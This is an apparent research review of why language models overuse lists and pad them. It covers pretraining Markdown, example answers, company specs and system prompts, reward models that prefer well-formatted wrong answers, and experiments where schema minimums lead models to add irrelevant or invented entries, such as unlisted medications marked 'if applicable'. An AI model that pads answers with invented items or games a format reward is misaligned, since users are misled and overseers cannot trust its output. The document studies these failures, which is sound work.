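The Llama model in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment already used lists before any preference training, about half as often as the versions that other teams later trained on ordinary preference data. Many of the lists in the later versions may therefore have come from sources other than raters or reward models.

The early lists could come from the web pages a model learns from first, or from the example answers it then learns to imitate. Developers can also ask for or discourage lists in written rules and system prompts (instructions an app places before each conversation).

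### Web text written in Markdown

Markdown formats plain text with ordinary characters, such as a hash sign for a heading, a hyphen for a bullet and double asterisks for bold. GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit use it. Freeburg argues in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) that models pick up a habit of structure from such sites during pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. The Pile, a widely used training dataset, includes both GitHub and Stack Exchange, and developers who filter web text for quality probably keep a lot of Markdown too. This part of the argument is plausible, but there are no precise public figures on how much of the data is Markdown.

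Freeburg also ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The base model, which has had only pretraining, and the tuned version each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten topics. The base model produced 28 Markdown features (headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold text) in 8,186 words, or 3.4 per 1,000. The tuned model produced 5 in 9,241 words, or 0.5 per 1,000. A model can therefore use this formatting before anyone has rated its answers, and in this case tuning reduced it.

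These numbers are uncertain, though. In another of Freeburg's experiments, the same tuned model produced 1.9 features per 1,000 words, more than three times its rate in the comparison with the base model. Freeburg used a compressed copy of the tuned model for that comparison, which may explain part of the gap. The paper gives only totals, so one or two heavily formatted essays could account for most of the 28. A base model also continues the text it is given rather than reliably following requests, so it might continue "Write a 1000-word essay" with a web page that has headings.

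Raters can also influence base models indirectly, through training data. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT became popular, so the model's training data probably included some chatbot answers. Some of the formatting it learned from the web may reflect the preferences of people who rated earlier models.

Pretraining could also affect the reward model, since developers usually build one from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten open reward models. Those built on Llama tended to favour "agency" (roughly, competence and achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (warmth and connection). The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the underlying language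 models.

They measured values, not formatting, so it is unclear whether a reward model would inherit a preference for lists in the same way. The Llama reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs without lists was neutral about lists, so it apparently didn't inherit one, but a different base model might give a different result.

### What a request for plain prose removes

Freeburg's larger experiment tested twelve tuned models from five companies. Each model wrote essays on everyday topics, once with no formatting instructions and once when told to write only flowing paragraphs, without headers, bullets, bold text or lists.

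| Models | Features per 1,000 words, no instruction | With the prose instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.4 to 6.3 | 0, except 0.9 for Haiku |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, eleven models used no formatting in their essays, and the twelfth used almost none. Two of the eleven had used none without it either, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on only three topics. A rate near 1 may reflect only a title above each essay.

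The result is good evidence that formatting in these models is a default that users can easily turn off. It doesn't show where the default came from, since a model could drop a habit on request whether it learned the habit from raters or from GitHub. But Freeburg used no system prompts, so a system prompt didn't cause the formatting in the first set of essays.

Removing the list also doesn't necessarily remove the habit of giving a certain number of points, and Freeburg didn't count the points in each essay. The paper's results for em dashes, its main subject, give some reason to suspect that the habit can remain. The prose instruction didn't mention dashes, and GPT-4.1's use of them fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6's use fell from 9.1 to 0.2 under the same instruction, so models differ a lot in how broadly they apply it.

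Freeburg proposes that pretraining creates a tendency towards structure, which raters then amplify because many of them are technical people who like organised writing. The paper contains no data from raters, so this is a conjecture. In the one model family where Freeburg compared a base model with its tuned version, tuning weakened the tendency. Freeburg responds that training amplifies the tendency at some companies and suppresses it at others, but concedes that an explanation that fits both outcomes is hard to test.

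Freeburg also uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything a company does after pretraining, including choosing example answers. Differences between companies' models therefore aren't evidence of differences between their raters. The fall from 6.3 features per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to none in GPT-5.4 isn't evidence that raters' tastes changed, either. Their tastes probably didn't change that much between the two models, and it seems more likely that OpenAI deliberately corrected the habit.

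### Example answers

Before collecting preferences, developers usually train the base model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to make each word of the examples more probable, so if the examples' writers like headings, the model will use them too.

This stage could also teach a default number of items, even if no rater prefers that number. Suppose 60% of the example answers to requests for advice have exactly five items, and nothing in the prompts predicts the number. The model that fits these examples best gives five items 60% of the time. If the app always picks the most likely next word, the model may give five items nearly every time.

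In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) trained models to format documents without using preference ratings. They built 800 training examples by fitting the text of existing documents, in its original order, into randomly chosen layouts of sections, lists and tables. They first trained the models on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward computed automatically from how similar the model's document was to the example.

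Some layouts had more slots than the document's text could fill, so a program filled the empty ones by fixed rules, without adding new meaning. This is a mild form of padding, and a model trained on the resulting examples could learn to fill every slot. A language model and human reviewers later cleaned the documents, however, and may have removed some of the filler. *FMBench* doesn't test whether the trained models pad.

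The experiment shows how a developer can train for format without raters, but it isn't strong evidence that the training changes much. Similarity to the reference text improved in all the models, while the structure score barely changed in the smaller ones. The structure score is also a strange measure, because it compares summaries of the two documents, and the summaries may not preserve headings or bullets.

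### Written rules and instructions to raters

Some formatting is company policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first version of its rules for how models should behave, made Markdown and a chatty style the default in conversation. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), kept Markdown as the default but called for using bold, italics and bullets "judiciously", to help the reader scan the answer. It also calls for "a direct answer rather than a list of facts", for example in reply to a question about the capital of France, and for thorough, detailed answers without uninformative or redundant text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention small edits but no change to the formatting rules.

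The rules set no usual number of items, but the examples may suggest one. The approved answer to a request for a witty podcast name is a bulleted list of three, and the approved answer to a request for a tweet about a sale on baked goods also gives three. Offering a choice is reasonable here, and neither request calls for a particular number, but a person or model that learned from these examples could conclude that three is the right number of suggestions.

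In one document, OpenAI objects to long lists in spoken answers. If a user asks what to consider when planning a birthday party, the assistant should name a few things and offer more detail. OpenAI rejects an answer with seven bullet points because it overloads the listener.

One of OpenAI's rules could encourage padding, though the rules as a whole don't permit inventing entries. Under that rule, if the best answer doesn't fit a requested format, the assistant should usually give the best answer that does. When a developer's schema requires five entries and only three true ones exist, this seems to favour filling the other two. But OpenAI also requires factual claims to be correct and tells the assistant to leave out inessential details it isn't sure of.

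Written rules can also reach a model through raters. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, OpenAI said it intended to use the Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. According to OpenAI's *LLM Specification*, a copy of its first draft, parts of the spec came from documents the company already used for RLHF. Some raters therefore probably worked under similar guidance, though this doesn't establish how they were told to treat lists.

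If a company tells raters to reward answers that are easy to scan, a rater who personally likes paragraphs may still choose the list. In the preference data, that choice would look like the rater's own preference, but it would reflect the company's policy. Instructions can also affect choices without favouring any format, as the request to pay attention to formatting may have done in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

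### System prompts

In *System Prompts*, Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives Claude in its apps. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, restricts formatting much more than OpenAI's rules do. Anthropic tells Claude to use the minimum formatting that keeps an answer clear and to write reports and explanations in prose. Claude should generally use a list only if the user asks for one, or if the answer has many parts and can't be clear without one. Anthropic also asks for concise answers and considers a one-line answer complete if it covers every part of the question.

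Another line in the prompt could have the opposite effect. It sets a minimum length of one or two sentences for bullet points unless the user requests otherwise. The rule is probably meant to prevent lists of fragments, but a user who asks for five countries starting with S may want only the names. Following the rule literally would add a sentence about each country, making the answer longer without changing the number of items.

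Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading such prompts as a record of what a model did before its developer told it to stop. The rule against bullet points in reports fits this reading, since Anthropic would have little reason to forbid them if Claude rarely used them. Freeburg's essays can be used to check this because the models wrote them without system prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.2 formatting features per 1,000 words, so it did have the habit. Claude Opus 4.6 used only 1.0, yet Anthropic kept its restrictions for the later Opus 4.7. It may have kept them as a precaution, or the model may use more formatting in everyday answers than in essays.

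OpenAI's experience makes the second explanation more believable. GPT-5.4 used no formatting in Freeburg's essays, but in May 2026 OpenAI updated a related model, GPT-5.5 Instant, to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The update covered both ChatGPT and the version for developers, so it probably changed more than the app's prompt. In January 2026, by contrast, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt.

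A formatting rule can set a convention or correct an existing habit. OpenAI set the Markdown default directly, while the update to GPT-5.5 Instant corrected something the model was already doing. Even a clear correction doesn't show where the habit came from, because a company would write the same rule whether the model learned to use bullets from web text, example answers or raters.

### How to tell the sources apart

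The most informative experiments would change one source and keep the others fixed, then measure how often the resulting models use lists.

| Possible source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | The amount of Markdown in pretraining | All later training |
| Example answers | Lists or prose with the same content | Base model and preference pairs |
| Raters' own tastes | Real labels, or ties wherever two answers differ only in form | Base model and example answers |
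| Instructions to raters | Whether raters should judge content alone | The raters and the answers they compare |
| System prompt | With or without the prompt | The finished model |

The last comparison is easy to make for Claude, because Anthropic publishes its app prompts and doesn't apply them to the version for developers. The first is expensive because it requires pretraining a model at least twice. A less expensive alternative starts with the method of Christian and colleagues, who trained reward models on different base models with the same preference pairs. Those reward models could then be tested on answers that differ only in whether they use a list. Christian and colleagues found that the base model's influence was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of preference data. A similar result for lists would suggest that changing raters isn't enough to remove the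 preference.

Zhang and colleagues added list-favouring pairs and showed that preference data can cause a preference for lists even when the base model stays the same. But they chose those labels themselves, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary raters contribute.

It may not be possible to assign each source a fixed share of responsibility, because the effect of rater preferences depends on what the model learned before. In the earlier example, the reward model always prefers a list, and training copies the best of five answers. One round raises the share of answers with lists from 40% to 92% in one model and from 10% to 41% in another, while a model that never writes lists stays at zero. Even if raters are responsible for most of the increase in lists, they would have had no effect if the model hadn't already learned to write some lists from web text and example answers.

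These experiments would also need to count the items in each list, because a model might learn to use lists from example answers and to make them longer from raters, or the other way round.

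## When form wins over correctness and fit

A habit of writing lists matters only if it harms the reader. This can happen when a rater or reward model chooses a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one, or when an answer has more or fewer items than the question calls for. Evidence of one problem isn't evidence of the other, because a reward model could favour headers and bold text without favouring a list of six items over a list of five.

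### Well-formatted wrong answers

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors when answers vary in style. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

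The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and programming, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, then rewrote each one in two plainer styles. This gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
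| **Right: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The reward model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

The Hard comparisons don't isolate the effect of formatting, because most of them pair a short answer with a long one, and even the Markdown versions are longer than the detailed plain ones. On the general-knowledge prompts, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489. Some people might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a one-sentence summary. That doesn't justify preferring the wrong answer in mathematics, where it fails to solve the problem.

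A rough calculation can separate the pull of correctness from the pull of style. Write *L*(*x*) for the log-odds ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) of an accuracy *x*. If the two pulls simply add, then

$$\text{correctness} = L(\text{Normal}), \qquad \text{style} = \frac{L(\text{Easy}) - L(\text{Hard})}{2}$$

A reward model that ignored style would have a style value of zero. The last two columns below come from this calculation and are approximate because each accuracy averages over very different tasks.

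| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.80 | 0.38 |

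A richer style raised an answer's score from the 2024 Skywork model about as much as correctness did. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy of the 20 leading models in Liu and colleagues' study, partly because it tended to favour plainer answers. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a model is unaffected by style.

### Newer reward models

The third row comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a newer model that does much better on Hard comparisons, mainly because it is better at spotting errors. Its preference for richer style fell by less than a third. Fein and colleagues found signs of overcorrection for length in newer reward models, including this one, so the remaining preference may be for Markdown or detail.

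Careful selection of the training data seems to matter a lot. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used an older and much smaller open dataset to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, which got only 42.4% of Hard comparisons right. They then estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to reweight the data and retrain the model, to try to improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy. Hard accuracy rose by 14 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.

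*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for existing correction methods and treats the loss on Easy comparisons as a drawback. But a successful correction should lower Easy accuracy. A reward model that ignored style would be right about equally often on all three kinds of comparison, at roughly its Normal accuracy, which was about 70% for the Gemma model. That model's original 87.6% on Easy comparisons included many it got right because the right answer also looked better. The correction lowered Easy accuracy most of the way to 70% but raised Hard accuracy only about halfway to it. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of formatting.

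In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to list the differences between two answers before choosing one. The judge labels each difference as material or immaterial, and treats length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. Its larger version averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench in November 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had averaged 82.6% on the same benchmark more than a year earlier, but Chen and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and call their own results state of the art.

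They also had to keep the judge itself from padding. Training rewarded it for naming differences that matched a reference list, so it could have scored higher by naming dozens. They therefore counted only as many of its claims as the list had entries. A similar cap might help with rubrics that reward an assistant for covering points.

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Liu and colleagues measured 50.2% Hard accuracy for a reward model trained on OffsetBias, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives 56.9% for the same model.

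Limited evidence suggests that these biases also carry over to the assistant. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the assistants trained on them using PPO. Assistants whose reward models did better on Hard general-knowledge comparisons lost less of their benchmark score when it was adjusted for style, but four cases are too few to establish much.

### Errors that raters miss

People also miss errors when an answer sounds good. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. In some cases they told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, but they did not show the raters these instructions. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The percentages below leave out refusals.

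| Tone | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

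The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time, a crowdworker had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

Crowdworkers did better at spotting irrelevant material. In answers written without a tone instruction, they reported it in 6.3% of cases, compared with 10.2% for the researchers. The sample is small, but it suggests that a hurried rater may be more likely to miss an invented item than an irrelevant one.

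Missed errors give form more influence over the labels. Suppose a rater compares a plain right answer with a formatted wrong one. The rater notices the error with probability *d* and then chooses the right answer. Otherwise the rater chooses the formatted answer with probability *f*. The right answer wins with probability

$$d + (1-d)(1-f)$$

If *d* is 21%, roughly the crowdworkers' rate without a tone instruction, and *f* is 75%, the right answer wins only 41% of the time. If the rater noticed half of the errors, that would rise to 62.5%.

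The value of *f* is a guess, and Hosking and colleagues varied tone rather than formatting. But they did find signs that an overall impression affects judgements of accuracy. Crowdworkers were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it belonged to a different prompt, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A tidy list might similarly make an answer seem more accurate. Developers may also use more careful raters now than these crowdworkers were in 2023.

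### Lists that don't fit the question

The largest relevant test of recent models' answers is ListQA, by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran. It has 9,045 factual questions based on Wikipedia tables, such as which films won a certain award between 2017 and 2022. Each question has 3 to 10 correct items, with an average of 4.67. At least three people assessed each question, and a later audit found errors in 1.7% of a sample.

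Human graders who went through 3,313 delivered items agreed with the benchmark's judge model on 92.8% of them.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 had the best F1 at 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0%. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7%. The models date from about April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

They don't report how many surplus items the models gave. But for three models, the human-graded sample makes it possible to work out the average number of items per answer:

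| Model | Items per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.0 | 15.5% | 19.1% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 gave slightly more items than the average true count in the full dataset, while Qwen gave about 50% more. Qwen also had the weakest knowledge of the answers, so it may have guessed more to raise its chance of including some true items. These averages can't show whether the number of items fit each question, because a model that always gave five items would also come close to the average true count.

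### Why a low score doesn't show padding

A model can score badly on ListQA without giving any extra items. If a question has five true items and the model gives five, but only two are right, its F1 is 40%. The reader still gets three wrong items, but the cause may be faulty memory.

Padding alone couldn't produce such low scores. Suppose a model knew every true item and added false ones until it reached ten, the most that the prompt allows. For a question with 4.67 true items, the average, its F1 would be

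$$\frac{2 \times 4.67}{10 + 4.67} \approx 64\%$$

A model that listed the true items in the required format and then padded the list would have to give about 21 items to score as low as GPT-5.4's 36.5%. Such a model could also never score zero, but Claude Opus 4.6 did on 39% of the questions.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested the role of knowledge by giving some models the Wikipedia page behind each question. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 16.0% to 80.5%. The formatting instructions stayed the same, so most of the original errors must have come from missing knowledge.

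Some low scores come from lists that are too short. When asked for large stadiums and arenas that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, with details of each, Claude Opus 4.6 listed only three of the five. The judge marked the Chase Center entry wrong because it omitted one of the home teams, and the answer's F1 was 50%.

Other answers do look like padding. The 2022 film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won four Academy Awards. Qwen 3.5 122B listed all four, but also listed Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound, which the film did not win. Its F1 was still 73%, twice GPT-5.4's average.

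### A minimum built into the benchmark

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran require at least three items for the format score. This is harmless for complete answers, but it rewards guessing when a model can recall only two of the true items. The prompt also encourages guessing by telling the models that every answer has between 3 and 10 items.

One question had four true items, and a model gave two of them, both correct. Its F1 was 67% and its format score was zero. Adding one invented item in the right format would have lowered its F1 to 57% but raised its format score to 100%, increasing the average of the two from 33% to 79%. This matters little in a benchmark that reports the scores separately, but a developer who used their average as a training reward would teach the model to pad its answers with invented items.

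Many models gave fewer than the minimum of three items. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 12.1% of questions and Gemma 4 31B on 29.0%. This is some evidence against a strong tendency to fill lists, at least on questions the model can't answer. Extended reasoning cut the share of lists that were too short from 20.2% to 0.7% for Qwen 3.5 35B but raised it from 14.0% to 21.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen's F1 rose only from 13.4% to 18.2%, so many of its lists probably reached the minimum with wrong items.

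Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared base and tuned versions of three models, and in all three the tuned version gave short lists more often. For Gemma 4 31B, the share of short lists was 3.6% before tuning and 29.0% after. One might expect the reverse if the training that follows pretraining taught models to fill lists. But they showed the base models five example answers, each with at least three items, and gave the tuned models none, which could explain the difference.

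### Default counts

ListQA can't show how many items models give by default, because the prompt states a range. It does offer a clue, though. If a model always gave five items and knew the same share *r* of the true ones whatever their number, its F1 would be

$$\frac{2rn}{5+n}$$

which is 0.75*r* for three true items and 1.09*r* for six. Scores would therefore be higher on questions with more true items. In fact, every model that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared did slightly better on questions with three true items than on those with more. A rigid habit of giving five items therefore seems unlikely here, unless the questions with longer answers are also much harder.

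A brief search of recent papers found no direct measurement of how often current models give three, five or ten items when nobody states a number, though one may exist. Barali and Paudel found over-counting when no count was stated, but this doesn't show whether models favoured particular numbers.

The test would be fairly easy to run because ListQA's questions are public and a researcher could vary their true counts by changing the dates, as in the World Cup example. The researcher would also remove the stated range from the prompt and supply the Wikipedia page, so that missing knowledge had little effect. With 400 questions spread evenly over true counts from one to eight, and typical random variation of 1.5 items, the slope from regressing the number of items delivered on the true count would have a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to distinguish a model whose item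 count fully tracks the true count from one whose item count tracks it only partly.

The slope could still miss a preference for round or familiar numbers. One way to measure a preference for five is

$$H_5 = \frac{P(m=5)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(m=4)+P(m=6)\right]}$$

One way to test whether a model favors five-item lists is to divide the share of its answers with five items by the average of the shares with four and six. If the content calls for four, five and six items equally often, a model that follows content should have a ratio close to 1. If 30% of its answers had five items, 12% had four and 8% had six, the ratio would be 3. The same calculation for three and ten would show whether the model favors those numbers too.

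A script or a person should count the items. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that seven chat models often miscounted the items in a visible list. When the true length was odd, Qwen models and a Gemma model tended to give a nearby even number, so counts from these models could show a preference for four or six items that doesn't exist. The count should also include points made in prose, where a habit of making five could remain.

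### Harmless conventions and harmful override

A convention is harmless if the reader gets the same correct information with little extra work. Examples are listing five countries on separate lines and always giving seven tips on sleep, if all seven are sound. A rater who chooses the tidier of two equally good answers also does no harm in that comparison.

Putting form ahead of correctness and fit becomes harmful when it leads a reader to a false belief or hides something the reader needs. A rater might choose a neatly formatted answer with the wrong dose of a medicine over a plain answer with the right one. An AI answer might list five drug interactions when only two are real. Cutting eight real interactions to a neat five could be just as dangerous, because the reader cannot tell that three are missing.

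True but irrelevant items are harder to judge. A student who finds the Moon's distance from Earth in a list of reasons why the Moon always shows the same face may repeat it as a reason in an exam. The same fact would do no harm under a heading such as "Other facts about the Moon". Labels can also make doubtful items useful. If a list gives two confirmed drug interactions and marks three others "possible, check with a pharmacist", the reader can tell which ones to rely on.

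## What models do when asked for more items than exist

Barali and Paudel gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, an email from the Enron archive that contains one request. The sender, Alan, asks the recipient to estimate what percentage of their time will go on one part of the company's business. The prompt told the model to list all the requests, and the output schema required at least three. The model returned three entries: the request, a sentence explaining that the accounting group knows the figure will be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan".

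All three entries are real text from the email, but software that made a to-do list from them would create two tasks that nobody asked for. Barali and Paudel chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it can't be used to judge how common padding is. They measure that in the rest of their study.

### The experiment

The researchers used 558 real documents, each containing between zero and six true items. The task depended on the document: models had to list the requests in an email, the next steps from a meeting, the purchases on a receipt, the skills or the tools in a job ad, the medications in a medical case report, the features in a product review, the people in a Wikipedia sentence or the speech in a passage from a novel. The true counts were based on annotations published with each dataset, which an AI assistant cleaned up under rules the researchers had set. One researcher checked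 every change by hand.

Each model had to produce a list from each document, either with no stated count or with a count of one, three or five. The count could appear in three places:

- In prose, as in "Extract up to 3 requests from this document."
- In the schema shown in the prompt, as a minimum or maximum number of entries. The model could still write whatever it liked.
- In the schema and also in the decoder, the software that picks each next token. The prompt was the same as for a shown minimum, but the decoder blocked the token that would close the list until it had enough entries.

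Barali and Paudel ran eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on their own hardware. For reference, they also ran six more models, most of them much larger, on hosted services. After a pilot on 60 documents, they publicly registered their five main comparisons and the tests they would use, so they couldn't pick whichever comparison looked best after the full run.

The table pools the eight models over documents that had fewer true items than the count of three or five.

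| How the prompt stated the count | Answers that over-counted | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to *k*" in prose | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly *k*" in prose | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% | 8.6% |

Showing a minimum raised the share of lists that exceeded the true count by about 20 percentage points. Enforcing the minimum brought that share to 90.1%, which is less surprising because the decoder rules out a shorter list. A model could then avoid over-counting only by filling the extra places with repeats or placeholders such as "N/A", and it rarely did.

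Models also missed the fewest true items when a minimum was enforced, because longer lists include more of them, so a developer who has people to filter the results might accept the padding. Showing a minimum did not reduce the number of missed items.

Even the models that over-counted least without a stated minimum did so on most documents when the schema showed one. Gemma 4 31B went from 14.4% to 62.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B from 23.1% to 60.9%. Only the two smallest models showed no large increase. Qwen3.5-2B already over-counted on 55.1% of documents and rose only to 60.4%. Qwen3.5-0.8B often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, which the scoring program treated as an empty list, so its over-count rate appeared to fall. Without that model, the pooled rate rose from 35.0% to 59.8%.

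All the hosted models also wrote longer lists when shown a minimum. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest increase, at 2.4 entries per list, compared with an average of 0.6 for the main eight models.

### Whether the minimum is what causes the padding

Two controls make it unlikely that models over-counted simply because adding a minimum changed the prompt. When a document already had enough true items, showing a minimum didn't lengthen the lists. Showing a maximum changed the schema just as much but hardly affected how often models over-counted. It did make them miss more true items.

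Models also made many mistakes when the prompt stated no count. Barali and Paudel therefore looked only at cases where a model had returned exactly the true number of entries without a stated count. In these cases, showing a minimum led to padding 35.2% of the time, and showing a maximum did so 5.0% of the time. They added this analysis after seeing the data, and a list of the right length can still contain wrong items. However, it is probably the clearest measure of the effect, because it compares adding a minimum with making a similar change to the same prompts.

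List lengths also moved towards the stated number. The share of lists with exactly *k* entries rose from 5.6% without a count to 35.5% with a shown minimum. On documents with at most two true items, raising the minimum from three to five added 0.6 entries on average, about 30% of the two extra entries requested.

### Documents with nothing to list

The 105 documents with no true items give the simplest test of whether a model can return an empty list. With no count stated, models listed at least one item 34.9% of the time. Showing models a minimum of one raised this to 42.3%, and enforcing that minimum raised it to 82.4%.

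A stated number can't explain the 34.9%. The instruction may explain part of it, since "List all the requests" suggests that there are some. Some of the entries may also be borderline cases that the counting rules exclude. Either way, models often fill a list that should be empty, even when nobody has asked for a particular length.

Developers who set a minimum are also most likely to set it at one. In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% required at least one item in a list of text entries or objects, and only 0.3% required two or more. Their results for minimums of three and five therefore apply to a small minority of published schemas, though developers may ask for such numbers more often in ordinary prompts, which the collection doesn't cover.

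### Real text and invented items

Most of the padding was real text from the document that wasn't the kind of item asked for. When models were shown a minimum number of items, this grounded padding made up 62.9% of the extra entries. Another 29.5% were invented, and most of the rest were pieces of a true item that the model had split.

One receipt recorded a single purchase, an almond and chocolate cream cheese product. Asked for at least three items, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". A medical case report mentioned three medications, and Ministral 3 14B reached five by adding a contrast agent and a sedative that weren't in the text, each marked "(if applicable)". The researchers selected both examples by a fixed rule rather than for effect.

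The 29.5% figure is uncertain because the program that labelled the entries was often wrong when it called something an invention. Correcting the figure with the researchers' own labels lowers it to 23.4%. The proportions were about the same when the request stated no count, so the minimum seems to have added more of both kinds without making models especially prone to invention.

Even the corrected figure probably overstates how much larger models invent, since the pooled share depends heavily on one weak model, Qwen3.5-2B. Judging by each model's average surplus, it produced about 40% of all surplus entries when a minimum was shown, because it wrote some very long lists. Among the hosted models, only 5.6% of surplus entries were inventions.

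An obvious safeguard is to check that each entry occurs in the source document. Barali and Paudel tried this after the main study, ignoring differences in capital letters, spacing and similar details. The check caught nearly all the inventions, letting through only 0.6%. But it let through 67.7% of the grounded padding and 52.4% of the split items. Applied to the mix of extras under a shown minimum, those rates give

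$$0.629 \times 0.677 + 0.075 \times 0.524 + 0.295 \times 0.006 \approx 0.47$$

which matches the 46.6% they measured. The check didn't let through all the grounded padding because models sometimes paraphrased it. It also rejected about a fifth of the true items, partly because the correct entries for meetings were summaries, which don't appear word for word in the transcript.

A source check will help less with a model that rarely invents items. When a minimum number of items was enforced, only 9.9% of the extra items were invented, and 65.6% of all extras passed.

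Models make similar extraction errors when the prompt sets no minimum number of items. Barali and Paudel cite Qian's *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), which examines how models extract hackers' names, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from security reports. About 66% of the wrong entries appeared in the report only as background, and about 1% had no support in it. When Qian added a sentence explicitly marking a fake vulnerability as unrelated, models still attached it to the attack in up to 26.7% of cases. Failing to recognise which text is relevant seems to be a separate problem from making things up.

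### Remedies in the prompt and schema

The simplest remedy is to leave out the minimum when the length of the list should depend on the document. For prompts that must keep a minimum, Barali and Paudel tested two changes. One added a sentence to the prompt: "If the document contains fewer than *k*, list all available ones." The other kept an enforced minimum but told the model to enter "N/A" if the information wasn't available. The table gives the share of answers that over-counted.

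| Model | No count | Shown minimum | Shown minimum, "fewer is fine" | Enforced minimum, N/A allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30.9% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 55.1% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 83.0% |
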